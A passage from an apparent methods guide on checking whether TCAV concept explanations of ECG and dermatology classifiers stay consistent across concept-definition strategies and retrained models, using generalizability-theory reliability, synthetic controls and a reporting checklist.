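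The analyst then repeats the whole comparison, with both strategies, in several retrained models. The reversals in *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* show why one model is not enough. Heat maps cannot replace these controls. The same paper found correlations of at most 0.053 between the size of the heat-map weights and the amount of irregular timing or ectopic beats in a window. It notes that this comparison tests something else, because a heat map can have large weights whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

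Synthetic series can serve as a control because the analyst knows what the labels depend on. In the generator by Mincu and colleagues, the user sets how likely each channel is to show the concept and how likely the label is to follow the concept. A harder test than their published experiment could let concepts share channels and appear gradually. The analyst would define each concept twice, once with series selected by their known labels and once with bare simulated waves, and check both definitions against the known effects.

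This check should include the size of the sensitivities, because the TCAV score counts only their signs and can be high for a concept with no effect. Passing the check shows that the procedure can recover a known effect, but not that the examples chosen for a real clinical concept are good ones.

### How many strategies and models to use

If the strategies pass, the analyst may want to average their scores over several retrained models. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates how reliable such an average is by splitting the variance of the scores into components. The variance between concepts is the signal. The concept-by-strategy variance measures how much the differences between concepts depend on the strategy, and the concept-by-model variance measures how much they depend on the trained model. The residual contains redraw noise and anything specific to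 one combination of concept, strategy and model.

With s strategies and m models, the reliability of the average is

reliability = V(concept) / [V(concept) + V(concept × strategy)/s + V(concept × model)/m + V(residual)/(s × m)]

Reliability ranges from 0 to 1. As an invented example, suppose the variances are 0.040 between concepts, 0.010 for the concept-by-strategy interaction, 0.020 for the concept-by-model interaction and 0.010 for the residual.

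| Strategies | Models | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.040 + 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.080 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.040 + 0.005 + 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.070 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.040 + 0.010 + 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.065 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.040 + 0.010 + 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.056 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.040 + 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.050 | 0.80 |

With one model and one strategy, adding a second model improves reliability more than adding a second strategy, because the concept-by-model variance is the largest source of error. Reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with a single model, however many strategies are used. Once there are two strategies and five models, however, a third strategy would raise reliability to 0.83, while a sixth model would raise it only to 0.81.

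A hospital that uses one fixed network needs scores for that network, including any differences from its retrained copies, so the concept-by-model variance counts as signal instead of error. The reliability is then (0.040 + 0.020)/0.080 = 0.75 with one strategy and 0.060/0.070 = 0.86 with two. Retraining would not help, because the added scores would describe networks the hospital does not use.

To estimate the components, the analyst needs a score for every combination of concept, strategy and model. A standard analysis of variance turns these scores into mean squares, written MS. With s strategies and m models,

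V(concept × strategy) = [MS(concept × strategy) − MS(residual)] / m

V(concept × model) = [MS(concept × model) − MS(residual)] / s

V(concept) = [MS(concept) − MS(concept × strategy) − MS(concept × model) + MS(residual)] / (s × m)

The variances above follow from mean squares of 0.500 for concept, 0.060 for concept by strategy, 0.050 for concept by model and 0.010 for the residual, with two strategies and five models. With only two strategies and a handful of concepts, the estimate of the concept-by-strategy variance is rough and can even be negative.

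Reliability also depends on which concepts the analyst tests. If the concepts were all similar, the variance between them might be 0.010 instead of 0.040. With the same errors, the reliability for two strategies and five models would then fall from 0.80 to 0.50. Adding a few obviously irrelevant concepts would raise the reliability without making the strategies agree any better.

The formula also leaves out shifts that affect all concepts equally, because they don't change the ranking. If simulation adds 0.1 to every score, the reliability stays the same. An analyst who wants to interpret the scores themselves has to add three terms to the denominator: the variance between strategies divided by s, the variance between models divided by m, and the strategy-by-model variance divided by s × m. A confound that all strategies share cannot appear in any of these components.

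### The concept detection score as an alternative

Schwinghammer and colleagues propose a simpler summary, the concept detection score. They studied networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, using eight concepts that dermatologists associate with one diagnosis or the other. They keep the TCAV score for concepts that indicate the class under study and use 1 − TCAV score for concepts that indicate the other class. They then average over the concepts in a group and over 20 runs. A score of 1 means that every concept shifts the network's prediction for every image in the direction dermatologists would expect.

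The team trained 16 architectures on each of three image collections and computed the scores of all 48 models on images from every collection. For each model, they took the largest difference in scores between collections. The median of these differences was between 0.013 and 0.030, depending on the training collection and the group of concepts, but the largest difference was 0.238. They conclude that changing the image collection hardly affects the concepts a model uses.

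This does not show that the scores would stay stable if the concept were defined differently. For each model, the team took the concept examples from the same separate dataset throughout and changed only the images for which it computed sensitivities. The choice of layer may also explain part of the stability, because the team used a layer just after the last convolution, where little of the network remains. If the remaining steps were affine, the gradient would be the same for every image, and changing the images could not change the score.

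The concept detection score has two further problems as a measure of consistency between strategies. First, it averages over concepts, so opposite errors cancel. If filtering gives two concepts 0.9 and 0.5, and simulation gives them 0.5 and 0.9, both strategies have a concept detection score of 0.7. Second, it assumes a correct direction for each concept, so it measures agreement with medical knowledge, not agreement between definitions. It therefore cannot include a concept such as patient sex, which has no correct direction. The score works better as a supplement, for instance to check whether two strategies match clinical expectation equally well.

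### What to report

Readers can judge a claim of consistency only if they know what the analyst compared. A report should include:

- the plan, with the concept's meaning, the strategies, the layers and the pass marks, and any later changes to it;
- for each strategy, the number of patients and windows, the window length, the preprocessing and the source of the comparison examples;
- separability in each layer, with its permutation null;
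- every TCAV score with its spread across patient redraws, separately for each trained model;
- the results at all four levels, including the counts of matching and opposite signs;
- the scores of the unrelated concepts and the results on synthetic series;
- every definition the analyst tried, including those that failed, and the reason for dropping each one.

When Nicolson and colleagues changed how they defined their concepts, they reported the results from before and after the change. Their CAVs for "dark borders" had depended mainly on the top of the image, so they added randomly flipped images and rebuilt the CAVs for all three possible confounders. The classifiers became more accurate and more of the scores became significant, but "ruler" still had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another.

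TCAV scores can look consistent by chance if an analyst leaves out the definitions that failed the consistency test. Six definitions of theta rhythm form 15 pairs. If each pair had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, 1.5 pairs would pass on average, and an analyst who published only the definitions in those pairs would appear to have a robust result.
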